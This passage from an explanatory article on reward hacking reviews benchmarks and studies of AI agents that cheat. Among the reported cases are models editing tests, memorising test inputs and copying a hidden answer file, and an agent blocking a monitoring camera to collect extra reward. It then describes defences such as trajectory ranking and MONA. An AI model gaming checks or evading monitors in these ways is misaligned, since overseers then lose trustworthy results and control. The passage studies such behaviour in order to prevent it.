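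Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found a clear positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards over sample trajectories in most of their environments, including some where hacking occurred. A designer who tests a proxy by its correlation with quality on existing behaviour can therefore miss the problem. The trend among small networks also does not reveal a sudden change at a larger size. The researchers tried to detect such changes by comparing a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Each detector did well on some tasks but barely better than chance on at least one other.

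### Do more capable models hack more?

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews the evidence from language models in 2025 and 2026 and finds it mixed on whether reward hacking gets worse as AI improves. Most of these studies concern cheating on tests. A test suite rewards only the finished result, so the agent gains by taking a shortcut and not by adding steps.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model could then pass only by breaking the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognises them. More capable models generally cheated more. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, cheated on 76% of one set of altered tasks. But Anthropic's newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The rates also depended heavily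 on the set-up. GPT-5's rate on another set fell from 54% to 9% when it could stop and ask for human help.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. Agents were asked to build 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. They could see tests of each feature on its own, but not the tests that combined features. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, and weaker models did worse on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden test scores partly reflects ability, because a weak model may try to make the features work together and fail. Weaker models would therefore look worse even if they never cheated on purpose. Some cases were clearly cheating, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

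*SpecBench* also found larger gaps on longer tasks. The worst gap was 21 percentage points among programs with fewer than 10,000 lines in the reference version, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The researchers suggest that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of visible tests. Longer tasks thus leave more behaviour that the proxy doesn't measure, and this effect is separate from the accumulation of errors in the bound.

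Training seems to matter at least as much as capability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that had both honest solutions and tempting shortcuts. One task takes about eight tool calls to solve honestly from a service log, but in one run OpenAI's o3 found a hidden file with the answers and copied them in two calls. The exploit rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but received much less reinforcement learning. All of the two DeepSeek models' later training differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but it does rule out size or architecture as the cause.

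Thaman also found that making the environments harder to exploit cut the rate by 5.7 points, or 87.7%, without reducing the number of tasks solved. However, models with rates near zero on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. A low rate may therefore partly mean that the honest solution was easy to find.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend between how capable a model is and how often it cheats. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which models had to break into simulated computer systems within set rules. Every model it analysed tried to cheat in some runs. AISI's researchers conclude that the details of training, including training meant to align a model with its developers' intentions, substantially affect the rate of cheating.

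The newest comparison is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives these rates:

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
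| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Some of the strongest models therefore hack least, which contradicts the simple claim that more capable agents hack more.

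A falling rate of reward hacking in more capable models wouldn't contradict Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt. They changed the agent and left the flawed reward alone, whereas AI companies change the model, the rewards and the safeguards from one release to the next. A company that repairs flaws in its rewards can lower the rate of hacking while its models become more capable. A stronger model trained on an unrepaired reward would still be more likely to find the flaw.

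Even a low rate of cheating per opportunity can lead to frequent cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate very close to 0%, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At a rate of 4.1%, that chance would be 98%.

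Measured rates of reward hacking also depend on how thoroughly researchers look for it. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR first searched o3's runs for unusually high scores. It found far more attempts when it read every run on the affected tasks, because many attempts had failed and so had not raised the score. Successful cheating can badly distort benchmark results. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an auditing agent to review Claude Opus 4.8 Max's runs on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software bugs. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out.

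### Ranking whole trajectories before training

A proxy reward is hackable when it ranks behaviours in a different order from their actual quality. A designer can look for this before training by ranking a few trajectories by hand and comparing that order with their returns. Knox did this with nine driving rewards and found that seven gave a crash a higher return than staying parked.

The trajectories should include the failures seen in the cases, such as a padded run, a run that stops too soon and a run that loops until time runs out. The table shows the check applied to four reports. A reader would rank the thorough report first and the tight one second, and would reject the other two.

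| Report | Steps | Average step score | Sum | Average | Sum after taking 0.4 off every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 40 | 0.85 | 34 | 0.85 | 18 |
| Tight | 8 | 0.90 | 7.2 | 0.90 | 4 |
| Padded | 40 | 0.30 | 12 | 0.30 | −4 |
| One excellent paragraph | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The sum again ranks the padded report above the tight one, and the average again ranks the single paragraph first. Only the last column matches the reader's order. But passing the check on four trajectories doesn't prove that a reward is safe. A mediocre report of 60 steps that average 0.55 would score 9 in the last column and rank above the tight report.

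The same comparison can show how much risk a reward allows. Suppose a car earns 1 for each stretch of road, a complete drive covers ten stretches, and the designer raises the crash penalty from 1 to 100. A complete drive scores 10, staying parked scores 0, and crashing after four stretches scores −96, which is the order a passenger would choose. If the car crashes after four stretches on a share p of its drives, its expected return is 10 × (1 − p) − 96 × p, which stays above zero until p reaches 9.4%. A car that crashes on one drive in eleven therefore still scores higher on average by driving than by parking. For parking to score higher once the car crashes more than once in a million drives, the penalty would have to be about 10 million.

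This check needs only arithmetic when the reward is a formula. With a learned reward, the designer has to run the reward model on the trajectories, and should include some that the agent produced during training.

### Training each step only for its immediate reward

The other protection is to shorten the agent's horizon. Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward fell less when agents gave little weight to later rewards. The error bound also shrinks with a shorter horizon, since it grows with 1 / (1 − gamma). At gamma 0, an agent one move from the goal has no reason to step back and forth, because stepping back earns no immediate reward.

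An agent that ignores the future entirely would fail at most tasks, since many useful steps help only later. *MONA* (2025), a training method from Google DeepMind, addresses this by having an overseer judge how useful each step is likely to be later. Training rewards each step only for its immediate result and for that judgement, so rewards from later steps don't count towards earlier ones.

The researchers tested MONA in a grid world where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designer wants only one box in the hole, but the agent earns a reward for each one. A camera monitors the hole, and the trajectory ends when it detects a box going in. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push in more. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended. Blocking the camera leads to reward only through the boxes pushed in later, so an agent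 trained step by step gains nothing from it unless the overseer approves.

Under MONA, the agent's plans can be only as good as the overseer's foresight. A step such as reading the list of alarms, which passes no check itself, would earn credit only if the overseer recognised that it was useful.

Shortening the horizon also doesn't correct a wrong step score. The trailer-editing agents already received each step score only for the step that earned it, but those with a constant weight on the scores still kept inspecting the film until their budget ran out. X's ranker doesn't plan ahead, and it still promoted posts that drew angry replies.
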